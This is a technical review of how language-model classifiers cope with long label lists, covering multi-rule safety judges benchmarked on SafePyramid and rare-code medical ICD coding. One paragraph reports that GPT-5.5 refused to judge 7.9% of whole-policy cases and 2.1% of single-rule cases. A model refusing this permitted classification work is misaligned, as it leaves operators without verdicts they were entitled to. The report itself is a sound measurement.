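In *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025) compared putting every label in one prompt with asking about one label at a time. They used Mistral-7B, a small model even for its time, and Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank in 77 categories. With all 77 names and descriptions in one prompt, macro-F1 was 4.0. They then asked a yes-or-no question about each label in turn and accepted the first label that received a yes. Macro-F1 rose to 58.4 when the labels came in random order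 and to 68.3 when those most similar to the text came first.

The descriptions helped when the model considered one label at a time. In a separate test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels, adding a description of about 50 words to the label's name raised Mistral-7B's yes-or-no accuracy on Banking77 from 81.6% to 88.8%. Asking about labels one at a time was slower, taking 42.5 seconds per text with the questions in random order and 18.8 seconds with them ranked, compared with 3.0 seconds for the single prompt.

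Asking about each label separately shortens the prompt, but the model can still confuse similar labels, such as Banking77's "Transfer failed" and "Transfer not received by recipient". If the model checks Banking77's 77 labels in random order and stops at the first yes, an average of 38 wrong labels come before the right one. Even if it wrongly accepted just 1% of wrong labels, it would get past 38 of them only 68% of the time (0.99^38). A harm judge that must find every violated rule can't stop at the first yes, so checking rules one at a time involves a different trade-off.

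### Number or similarity

Longer lists usually contain more labels that resemble each other, so it takes a deliberate experiment to tell whether length or similarity lowers accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues ran such an experiment on the photographs in CIFAR-100, merging its 100 classes at random instead of by meaning. The error stayed roughly constant however many classes they made. They explain that a random class is scattered over many regions, which breaks an assumption of their theory. Similarity could also explain the result, because random merging leaves most lookalikes, such as two kinds of tree, in different classes even when there are few classes. Merging by meaning puts them together, so the hardest distinctions disappear as the list gets shorter. In this experiment, the number of classes had little effect unless the hard distinctions changed with it.

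*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) more directly separates the number of distractors from their similarity to the target, in a task where a model must retrieve a code from a long text. The text always contained 50 distractors, but the number that closely resembled the target varied. Accuracy was 100% with no close distractors, 67% with one and 33% with two. When all 50 were close, the model failed all 15 trials. Codes in the same format but with a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy at any number tested.

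How similar a distractor must be to the target to reduce accuracy probably depends on the task. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), distractors of the same type as the target were about as harmful as nearly identical ones, while scores were 18 to 47 points higher with a mixture of types. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also reports lower accuracy with more similar distractors. Models wrote longer chains of reasoning when distractors were more similar, but not when they were longer.

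The number of distractors still matters, especially for weaker models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the number and similarity of distractors separately. On mathematics problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 50 lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 44.0% for Llama 3.1-8B but only from 92.5% to 91.0% for Qwen3-14B. More similar distractors reduced average accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies and from 87.8% to 79.7% on mathematics, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on a third task.

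When Ye and colleagues filled their groups of ten with similar, dissimilar or random labels, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. Similarity could still matter, because, as they point out, the model may have to separate similar labels in a later round even if they start in different groups. The experiment therefore changed only when the model made these close comparisons.

These experiments suggest that, for a capable model and a moderately long list, similarity between labels harms accuracy more than the number of labels does, but none of them uses harm categories. A direct test could start with a 14-category policy and a set of texts whose correct categories are clear. One version would add 36 categories from unrelated fields, such as tax or building regulations. Another would add 36 categories that closely resemble the existing harms, and a third would keep the original 14 but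 pad the prompt to the same length with irrelevant text. Each version would need runs with the categories in several random orders, and separate scores for the category and the safe/unsafe verdict. Annotators would also have to confirm that the original label was still the best one after the similar categories were added, since otherwise an apparent mistake might be a reasonable answer.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) uses a related design for Korean proofreading. A model must find the one incorrect sentence among up to 100. The correct sentences come from either an easier pool or one that includes harder material, so the difficulty of the alternatives can change while their number stays the same.

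If only the near neighbours lowered accuracy in the harm test, the designer should merge them or write rules to tell them apart. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) automates the rule-writing. Its method finds pairs of labels that a model confuses on training data, ensures that both labels appear among the candidates and adds a rule for choosing between them. If unrelated categories and padding lowered accuracy as much as near neighbours did, it would be better to shorten the prompt, for example by using a shortlist of labels.

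## Judging many policies in one prompt or one at a time

Some operators want to know every rule that a conversation violated, which requires a separate yes or no for each rule. A judge can make these decisions in one call, with the whole policy in the prompt, or in separate calls with one rule in each.

In either format, a judge is less likely to get every rule right as the number of rules grows, even if it is equally accurate on each one. If it decides each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that all n verdicts are right is p^n. A judge with 96% accuracy per rule gets all ten rules of a policy right 66% of the time, but all 30 rules only 29% of the time. To get all 30 right 90% of the time, it would need about 99.6% accuracy per rule.

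To show that the length of a prompt confused the judge, researchers therefore need to give the same judge the same rules together and separately, rather than rely on a low exact match on a long policy.

### OpenAI's multi-policy test

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight models that classify text under whatever policy the operator supplies. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label for every policy.

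The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%. Training on policies clearly helped, since gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI built the larger safeguard model from, scored 32.5%.

The test has no one-policy control, so it doesn't measure how adding policies affects accuracy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in each prompt either, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. The same document reports an F1 of 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, but this can't serve as the control because the texts and the metric are different.

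### SafePyramid's three levels

*SafePyramid*, published in June 2026, gives much more detail about its policies. Its 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot cover ten domains, including privacy, fraud and discrimination. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the judge must list every rule the chatbot violated.

At L0, the simplest level, the judge can decide each rule independently. About half the rules are distractors, which concern the same topic as the conversation but describe something that didn't happen in it. L1 keeps the L0 rules and adds exceptions and conditions that change how they apply. L2 rewrites the policy around an invented regulatory framework, so the judge must learn new terms from the prompt instead of relying on what it already knows about safety.

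GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the ten general models tested. The last column below shows the accuracy per rule that would produce the model's exact match if errors were independent, calculated as the exact match raised to the power 1/n.

| Level | Rules per policy | Violated rules | Exact match | Implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| L1 | 28.7 | 6.3 | 35.3% | 96.4% |
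| L2 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 12.9% | 94.0% |

The number of rules alone could explain the drop from L0 to L1, but not the drop from L1 to L2. If GPT-5.5 had kept its L0 accuracy per rule, it would have scored about 33% on L1's 28.7 rules, slightly less than it did. If it had kept its L1 accuracy per rule, it would have scored about 30% on L2's 33 rules, more than twice its actual score, so the L2 rules must have been harder for it.

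These low scores don't mean that GPT-5.5 let most of the harmful conversations through, since an incomplete list of violations still flags the conversation.

### How far the independence assumption holds

Errors on different rules are unlikely to be fully independent. A confusing conversation can cause several mistakes at once, and a mistake about an exception can lead to another about the rule it modifies. When errors cluster, more conversations have none, so exact match is higher than it would be if the same number of errors were independent. The formula then overestimates accuracy per rule.

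Another of the benchmark's metrics, the rule disagreement rate, provides a check. It is the number of missed and wrongly flagged rules divided by the number of rules in either the judge's answer or the reference. Combined with the average number of violated rules, it puts limits on the number of errors per conversation without assuming independence. For GPT-5.5, the disagreement rates of 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% correspond to roughly 0.6 errors per conversation at L0, 1.0 to 1.1 at L1 and 2.1 to 3.0 at L2.

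Accuracy per rule is then about 96% at both L0 and L1, which agrees with the simple calculation. At L2 it is between 91% and 94%, so the errors there cluster somewhat, and the rules are, if anything, harder than they appear in the table.

Average accuracy can still hide differences between types of rule. In most models, most L0 errors, often more than 90%, were on rules that the conversation clearly settles, and few were on distractors. If all of GPT-5.5's L0 errors fell on the 7.7 clearly settled rules in an average policy, its accuracy on them would be about 92%. L1 also adds about seven conditional rules per policy, which never belong in the list of violations because they only change the verdict on another rule. A judge that follows this gets them all right, which could offset extra errors on the exceptions. The L1 rules that require judgment may therefore be harder even though the average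 accuracy is the same.

Other models don't follow GPT-5.5's pattern, and the added rules evidently hurt some more than others. Grok-4.3 fell from 52.7% at L0 to 19.3% at L1, below the roughly 32% expected from the number of rules alone. Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 41.0% to 30.2%, above the expected 20%.

### Rules that change other rules

A published example shows how much the links between rules matter. A user wants to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time, and the chatbot helps. The exchange violates six of the 17 rules at L0. When the L1 policy adds 13 rules, the correct list of violations drops three of those six and adds four others.

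Rule 17, for instance, forbids the chatbot from outlining how to collect sensitive voice data without asking users. Rule 18 lifts this ban if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk, but the chatbot must then describe a way to verify parental consent. It didn't, so the correct answer lists Rule 18 instead of Rule 17. Rule 12 forbids suggesting anonymization as a way around consent, but Rule 19 allows it if the chatbot adds a caveat. The chatbot added one, so the correct answer lists neither rule.

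A condition can have the opposite effect. Rule 7 requires any code to come with advice to consult a professional. Under Rule 24, a user who mentions a tight deadline must also receive a warning about legal penalties. The chatbot gave the advice but omitted the warning, so it violated Rule 7. A judge that received only Rule 7 would find no violation, which would be correct under the rule's wording but wrong under the policy.

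The models' errors changed as these links appeared. At L0, a common mistake was matching keywords without checking what the chatbot had claimed. For example, GPT-5.5 flagged a chatbot for suggesting that an AI could be a co-author, although the chatbot had attributed that view to others and then rejected it. At L1, exceptions caused the most errors in most models, often because a model reacted to one phrase in the exception and missed other facts that ruled the exception out. At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a conditional rule as violated instead of using it to decide the verdict on another rule.

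Some apparent errors may be reasonable readings of a policy. In the voice-recording example, Rule 20 requires the chatbot to warn that a boss's claim of authority needs legal verification. The chatbot said that such claims "need verification" and recommended consulting a professional, but the reference label marks the rule as violated. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Domain experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the samples they reviewed. The benchmark has no human score for comparison. Even if only 1% of labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 75% on exact match at L1.

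### Whole policies and single rules

*SafePyramid* also tests judges on one rule at a time and combines the answers into a list. Its main score for this comparison is less strict than exact match because it averages the results at four levels of tolerance. For a conversation with six violated rules, two levels require a perfect answer, and the other two allow up to one missed rule and one wrongly flagged rule.

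| Model | Format | L0 | L1 | L2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |

Judging one rule at a time more than doubled the average score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b but barely changed that of GPT-5.5. The one-rule prompts were shorter, and they also organized the relevant parts of the policy around the rule. With the whole policy, the judge had to find the exceptions and definitions itself. The smaller model's gain may therefore come from the shorter prompts, the organization, or both.

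L0 comes closest to separating the two changes, because its rules don't depend on each other and there should be little to organize. There, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gained 8.5 points and the 20b version gained 2.6, while GPT-5.5 lost 6.2. At L1, where the organized context could help most, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gained 52.6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 13.1. Most of the benefit probably came from gathering the linked rules together, although a smaller model may also do better with one question at a time. A cleaner test would add a third format, with the whole policy in one prompt but each rule next to its exceptions and conditions.

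GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of cases when given the whole policy but only 2.1% when given single rules, and the scores leave these cases out. If refusals counted as failures, its average would be about 49.9 with the whole policy and 54.3 with single rules, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 1.3. Counting them may be closer to practical use, since an operator would still have to deal with those cases.

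Some guard models scored low even when judging one rule at a time. DynaGuard-8B, designed for custom policies, averaged 6.5, and ShieldLM-14B-Qwen averaged 0.6. Both can return only an overall verdict, so the benchmark could not test them on whole policies.

### The same criteria together and separately

Research on judging the quality of chatbot replies offers more direct comparisons. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts when it receives each criterion alone and when it receives them all in one prompt. One test set, HealthBench, contains medical conversations with a checklist for each reply, and the researchers used up to ten criteria per conversation.

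Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both formats on 88.7% of the individual criteria, but its verdicts on the whole checklist matched for only 36% of conversations. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73.3% and 8%. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeat runs in the same format agreed at least 98% of the time.

Longer lists of criteria caused larger changes. On answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Verdicts also changed when the researchers reordered the criteria or added others from unrelated conversations.

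However, different verdicts aren't necessarily worse. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as a reference judge on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B agreed with it slightly more often when judging the criteria separately (83.0%, against 81.5% together), but Qwen3-8B agreed with it more often when judging them together (77.3%, against 72.9% separately), as did Llama-3.1-8B. Related criteria may provide useful context, such as what counts as a separate fault. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so agreement with it is only a rough measure of accuracy.

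The researchers also trained judges to reason about each criterion in a joint prompt as they would if it appeared alone. On HealthBench, this raised the agreement between Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts from 81.9% to 87.4%, but its joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Training a judge to be more consistent can therefore make it less accurate if its separate verdicts were less accurate than its joint ones.

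A comparison against human judgments also found no advantage for separate calls. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which of two replies was better on five criteria, including safety. Separate calls lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.2 points when the models returned only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also had to write a rationale before each verdict. With rationales, every model scored lower in separate calls. The rationales in separate calls were about twice as long but agreed less with the human preferences.

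This result may not carry over to harm policies with 30 rules, because the test used only five broad criteria and involved comparing two replies rather than finding violations. Human annotators also rated the two replies equal on safety in 94.6% of cases, so the test provides little evidence about detecting serious harm. Still, one risk of joint judging seems relevant to both tasks. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, reports that joint judging generally made models less sensitive to conflicts between criteria, such as when one reply is better on one criterion but worse on another. A harm judge could similarly let a clear violation of one rule influence its verdict on the next.

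A model can still judge each policy separately within a single prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt used at Meta in which the model answers for each policy in turn before giving an overall verdict. In a related format, the model makes a first decision, answers narrower questions about the content and then decides again. On one moderation task, this second format raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

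Much of that gain came from better confidence scores. Without the intermediate questions, the model gave almost every answer a near-maximum confidence score, so its developers had trouble finding a threshold that separated strong cases from weak ones. Liu and colleagues did not compare this format with separate calls for each policy.

### Reasoning effort, agent harnesses and cost

More reasoning can help a model handle complicated policies without splitting them up. In *SafePyramid*, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting made little difference at L0 but added 5.5 points to its matching score at L1 and 14.5 at L2. The extra reasoning helped most when the model had to connect rules or learn new definitions.

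An agent harness, which is software that lets a model work through a task in several steps and check its results, had a similar effect. On a sample of 900 cases, the Claude Code harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's matching score from 52.6 to 62.0 at L1 and from 35.4 to 42.6 at L2, but only from 74.2 to 75.5 at L0. Even with a harness, it found the exact set of violated rules in only 20.4% of L2 cases, compared with 19.4% without one, so most of its L2 gain came from answers that were nearly right. GPT-5.4 gained about two points on average with either of two harnesses.

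All these methods require more computation. Judging one rule at a time would take about 29 requests for an average L1 policy, and each request repeats the conversation. However, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that making a separate call for each criterion multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but increases the cost much less. This is probably because a judge has to reason about every criterion in either format.

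They tested three LLM judges in both formats on nine sets of human judgments, and the format did not change their main conclusions. They also tested the decision model Jev, which can judge all the criteria in one request. Across both formats, the LLM judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev. With separate calls, Jev was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in four.

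Using Jev first and sending uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money but added little accuracy, because the two tended to make the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Asking a second model about each rule is therefore a weak check if both models misread the rule in the same way.

In the whole-policy test, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost much less than GPT-5.5 and came within about two points of its average matching score. Gemini-3.5-Flash was the cheapest of the general models and scored 49.6, compared with 54.2 for GPT-5.5.

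An operator can also reduce computation by running the larger judge on fewer texts. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. Selecting the relevant policy before judging also reduces computation. If the operator wants a verdict on every rule, it can group each rule with its exceptions and definitions when it writes the policy. It has to do this only once, because the links between rules are the same for every conversation.

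## Rare labels: what medical coding has found

Most categories in a long taxonomy may hardly ever occur, which leaves a trained classifier few examples of them to learn from. This happens in medical coding, where most research uses MIMIC, a public collection of records from intensive-care and emergency patients at one American medical centre. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, counted about 26,000 different ICD-10 codes in the latest version, MIMIC-IV. About 18,000 of them (69.6%) appear fewer than ten times.

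*Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 50 most frequent codes in the older MIMIC-III dataset make up 34% of all code assignments. Yet every hospital stay in the dataset has at least one code outside the top 50. Even the top 800 codes fully cover only 20% of stays, so a classifier limited to those codes would leave the other 80% incomplete.

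Many studies have nevertheless tested their models only on the 50 most common codes. That choice can change which model looks better. CAML, a model from 2018, scored lower than a simpler network on the top 50 codes but higher on the full set.

### How a trained coder works

*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) describes the trained coding model that later studies most often use as a baseline. PLM-ICD makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every code, in three steps.

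PLM-ICD first encodes the note. A discharge summary, the report a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital, averages about 1,500 words in MIMIC-III. The language models PLM-ICD builds on typically accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so PLM-ICD cuts the note into segments and passes each one through a model pretrained on biomedical text. The result, H, contains one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, representing that token's meaning in context.

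The second step is label-wise attention. For each label, the model gives every token a weight, and the weights for a label add up to 1:

Z = tanh(VH), A = softmax(WZ)

The model learns the matrices V and W in training. W has one row per label, so the model can pick out different relevant words for each label. For a broken wrist, it might put most of the weight on "distal radius fracture", and for diabetes, on "metformin". Adding up the token vectors with these weights gives Dᵢ, a summary of the note specific to label i.

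Finally, the model scores each label by comparing that summary with another learned vector, Lᵢ:

pᵢ = sigmoid(Lᵢ · Dᵢ)

The sigmoid function turns the result into a probability, and PLM-ICD assigns every code whose probability exceeds a threshold.

Using separate attention for each label matters more when there are many labels. Huang and colleagues compared LAAT, an earlier model with this label-wise attention, with a version of the language model BERT that used one summary of the note for all labels. On the 50 most common codes, LAAT's micro-F1 was 71.5 and BERT's was 65.4, a gap of about 6 points. On all 8,921 codes, the scores were 57.5 and 40.9, a gap of about 17 points.

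The same design explains why rare codes get poor detectors. Each code has its own row of W and its own Lᵢ, which the model can learn only from whether each training note has that code. A note pushes the code's score up if the code is correct and down if it isn't. If a code occurs in five of MIMIC-III's 47,724 training notes, each pass through the data pushes its score up five times and down 47,719 times, and a detector that never assigned the code would be right for 99.99% of the notes.

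A classifier also learns little from five examples about which words matter. ICD-10 has a code, W59.22, for being struck by a turtle. If the only three training notes with that code also mentioned a swollen foot, they wouldn't show whether the turtle or the foot was the reason for it. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a code's F1 rises with its number of training examples up to about 100 and then levels off. The paper also points out that a code with no examples would have untrained weights, so developers leave such codes out of the label set.

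Errors in the reference labels make rare codes even harder to learn. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, found that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III are under-coded by up to 35%, because the hospital's coders left them off records where they applied. Each omission turns a positive training example into a negative one. Such omissions can do less harm to a common code than to a code with five examples, although the 35% figure doesn't show how often coders omit rare codes. The labels are also dated. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022) warns that MIMIC-III reflects American coding practice only up to 2012.

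### How a good average hides the rare codes

Suppose a test set has 10 common codes, each correct for 100 notes, and 20 rare codes, each correct for one note. For each common code, a coder finds 80 of the 100 correct notes and wrongly assigns the code to 20 others. The coder never assigns a rare code.

| Codes | Correct assignments | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 common | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |
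| 20 rare | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30, micro-F1 | 1,020 | 800 | 200 | 0.79 |
| All 30, macro-F1 | | | | 0.27 |

The coder fails on two-thirds of the codes but still has a micro-F1 of 0.79. Detecting every rare code perfectly would raise micro-F1 only to 0.80, but would raise macro-F1 to 0.93.

Rare codes can lower a model's macro-F1 sharply while barely changing its micro-F1. Liu and Nguyen trained a model on MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 records and scored it with and without the codes that occur fewer than ten times. Micro-F1 was 57.5 on the 8,000 more common codes and 56.6 on all 26,000, while macro-F1 fell from 27.9 to 10.2. A simpler version of the model had a micro-F1 of 8.4 on the rare codes alone.

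A 2023 replication study of six older trained coding models, summarized by Gan and colleagues, found that all of them struggled with rare codes, including PLM-ICD, which consistently did best. Cutting notes from 4,000 words to 2,500 made little difference, so note length was not the main problem. The study also corrected the usual macro-F1 calculation. This correction doubled the scores, so macro-F1 figures from before and after 2023 may not be comparable.

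No model in the replication had an exact match rate above 1.1%. In a small British study, human coders got 54% of 50 hospital stays exactly right, though these were probably easier cases than MIMIC's.

Gan and colleagues also measured how much of PLM-ICD's error comes from picking the wrong code within the right category. They divided the number of codes that the prediction and the reference shared by the number that appeared in either. On MIMIC-IV, this overlap was 42% for full codes and 51% when only the first three characters had to match, so ignoring the finer distinctions removed only a small part of the error.

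### Giving rare labels more to match

If a label has few examples, a model can learn about it from other sources. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, use three of them. (Other researchers train models on the ICD tree itself, so that rare codes can borrow from their relatives.)

One approach to rare codes is to give the classifier synonyms, because doctors seldom use the official wording. They may write "former smoker" or "quit tobacco" where ICD has "history of tobacco use". For each code, CoLa-ICD collects the official description, synonyms from a medical dictionary, and abbreviations and everyday phrases that a language model suggests. It uses each term as a separate query to the note, so a code with hardly any examples still has several phrases to match.

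CoLa-ICD also uses co-occurrence, the tendency of some codes to appear together. It measures how much more often codes i and j share a record than they would by chance:

PPMI(i, j) = max(log [Pr(i, j) / (Pr(i) × Pr(j))], 0)

If two codes each appear in 1% of records, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.5%, that is 50 times the chance rate, and the link is strong. CoLa-ICD keeps the ten strongest links for each code and mixes information from the linked codes into its representation.

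The third source is contrastive learning, which trains the model to separate a correct code from similar wrong ones. For every correct code, the model has a vector f for the evidence it found in the note and a vector p for the code. The training loss is lowest when f is close to its own code and far from the others:

loss = −log [exp(sim(f, p)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(f, pⱼ)/τ)]

Here sim measures similarity, τ controls how sharply the loss penalizes near misses, and the sum runs over the correct codes and 128 wrong ones. About 30% of the wrong codes are those most similar to the evidence, so the model trains on the confusions it is most likely to make. The rest are random.

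Cheng and colleagues report micro-F1 by how often a code occurs in the training data. The figures below are for ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. PLM-CA is a close relative of PLM-ICD, and GKI-ICD is the best earlier model that adds outside knowledge about the codes.

| Training examples | Number of codes | PLM-CA | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 480 | 0.598 | 0.632 | 0.659 |
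| 101–500 | 1,067 | 0.425 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| 51–100 | 960 | 0.273 | 0.398 | 0.426 |
| 11–50 | 3,906 | 0.153 | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| 1–10 | 19,532 | 0.023 | 0.127 | 0.204 |

CoLa-ICD improves most over GKI-ICD on the rarest codes, with a gain of 0.077. On the older ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III, F1 for the rarest codes rose from 0.132 to 0.194. In one MIMIC-III note, CoLa-ICD matched the phrase "actual drinking of bleach" to a rare code for caustic poisoning that GKI-ICD missed.

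Removing the added terms lowered F1 on the rarest ICD-10 codes the most, from 0.204 to 0.155. Without contrastive learning it fell to 0.173, and without co-occurrence to 0.181. Co-occurrence may help less because a code seen only once or twice can appear strongly linked to others by chance. Even with all three additions, an F1 of 0.204 means that the model still fails to assign most of the rarest codes correctly.

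Records coded in an older version of ICD can also help with rare codes. Liu and Nguyen build each label's representation from its written description, which lets one model learn from records coded in different versions. Adding ICD-9 records raised micro-F1 on the 18,000 rare ICD-10 codes from 8.4 to 10.7, although only 24% of ICD-9 codes have an exact counterpart in ICD-10.

Training a model on code descriptions alone doesn't teach it to code real notes. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained several language models on all 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions. The models then returned the right code at least 97% of the time when given a description, but at most 0.01% of the time when given a full clinical note. After further training, one small model's first suggested code was right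 69% of the time, but Hou and colleagues did not test truly rare codes separately.

### Looking codes up instead of learning them

Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system, also called Code Like Humans, in which a language model searches the index and then checks the full list, as human coders do. The system needs no training examples for individual codes.

The system first extracts phrases, such as "sepsis", from the note that might justify a code. For each phrase, a search tool finds the ten closest terms in the index, and the language model selects the relevant ones. The index lists sepsis under A22.7 when it is due to anthrax and under T81.44 when it follows a medical procedure, so both codes may become candidates.

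The model then checks the candidates in groups, usually one ICD chapter at a time. For each group, it receives the note, the chapter's guidelines and the candidates, and picks one code or none. In the last step, it reviews the codes it picked together, using ICD's notes on which codes exclude each other, and produces the final list.

Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on records in which people had marked the evidence for each code. With a list of about 1,000 possible codes, its largest version scored a micro-F1 of 0.43 and a macro-F1 of 0.28. PLM-ICD scored 0.48 and 0.25, so it did better on common codes and slightly worse on rare ones.

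They also ran a medium-sized version with the full list of about 70,000 codes. Micro-F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and macro-F1 from 0.24 to 0.14. The longer list therefore hurt rare codes more, even though the system never puts the whole list in one prompt. The system's advantage over PLM-ICD on rare codes appeared only with the short list. With the full list, the medium-sized version's macro-F1 was below the 0.21 that PLM-ICD scored with 6,000 codes.

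The system systematically missed some kinds of code. For tumours, injuries and external causes, the search often failed to find the right index term even with evidence that human experts had marked. For mental disorders, eye conditions and factors such as a patient's history, the search worked better with the experts' evidence, but the model often failed to extract the relevant phrase. It overlooked abbreviations ("Hx of CVA", a history of stroke), remarks such as "quit smoking", drug names such as warfarin, and mentions of depression and anxiety. Many of these phrases describe a patient's background or treatment rather than a current disease.

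### Comparing the two approaches

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (September 2026), Yock, Cao and colleagues compared PLM-ICD with Code Like Humans, which they call CodeSeeker after its code repository. They also built a free-form agent, a language model that can use nine search and reference tools in any order but can submit only codes that its searches have returned.

The study used 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, chosen so that rare codes would be well represented. Even so, only about 10% of the correct code assignments were for rare codes. The table groups codes into bands by how often they occur in PLM-ICD's training data and shows micro-F1 within each band.

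| System | Rare (0–100) | Uncommon (101–1,000) | Common (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| CodeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 |
| Free-form agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Free-form agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |

CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.560 on rare codes, more than twice PLM-ICD's score. The two scored about the same on uncommon codes, and PLM-ICD did better on common ones. Because "rare" here includes codes with up to 100 training examples, the 0.560 can't be compared with CoLa-ICD's 0.204 on codes with at most ten. Yock and colleagues did not test CoLa-ICD, so it is unclear how much of CodeSeeker's lead on rare codes would remain against a trained coder with richer labels.

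The results depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-5.2, CodeSeeker was barely ahead of the free-form agent on rare codes and well behind it on common ones. Yock and colleagues tried four other models in the free-form agent, and two of them scored slightly below PLM-ICD on rare codes.

Looking up codes helped mainly with rare ones. Without lookup, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 fell from 0.354 to 0.182 on rare codes but only from 0.577 to 0.498 on common ones. Even with lookup, the agents often chose the wrong codes from their search results. Across the 150 notes, their searches returned between 63,000 and 178,000 codes, depending on the model. The agents submitted less than 4% of these, and between 36% and 56% of the submitted codes were correct.

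Some of the errors are debatable. One patient had bowel inflammation, possible appendicitis and a history of sleep apnoea. The agent submitted a code for each, but the reference omits sleep apnoea. Yock and colleagues consider the sleep apnoea code defensible under the coding rules, though it counts as a false alarm.

### Codes that depend on other codes

A second test covered injuries and their external causes. A patient who breaks a wrist in a fall may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place where it happened. Some of these codes end in a character that must match across the set. Yock and colleagues selected 153 notes with such codes and scored only the 480 correct assignments from the two relevant ICD chapters.

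| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Free-form agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Free-form agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.265 |

CodeSeeker failed almost completely in the same chapters where Motzfeldt and colleagues had found its search weak. Its search starts from phrases in the note, but the guidelines often require a place code whether or not a phrase in the note suggests one. The free-form agent had the highest score on rare codes, though its lead over PLM-ICD was within the margin of error. PLM-ICD was slightly ahead on uncommon codes and far ahead on common codes in Yock and colleagues' table, although they write that the agent led on uncommon codes too.

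PLM-ICD does not use the guidelines. It probably does well because it has learned from thousands of records which codes this hospital's coders usually add to an injury. These habits are the medical counterpart of the unstated annotation conventions that Jev missed in the hate-speech task.

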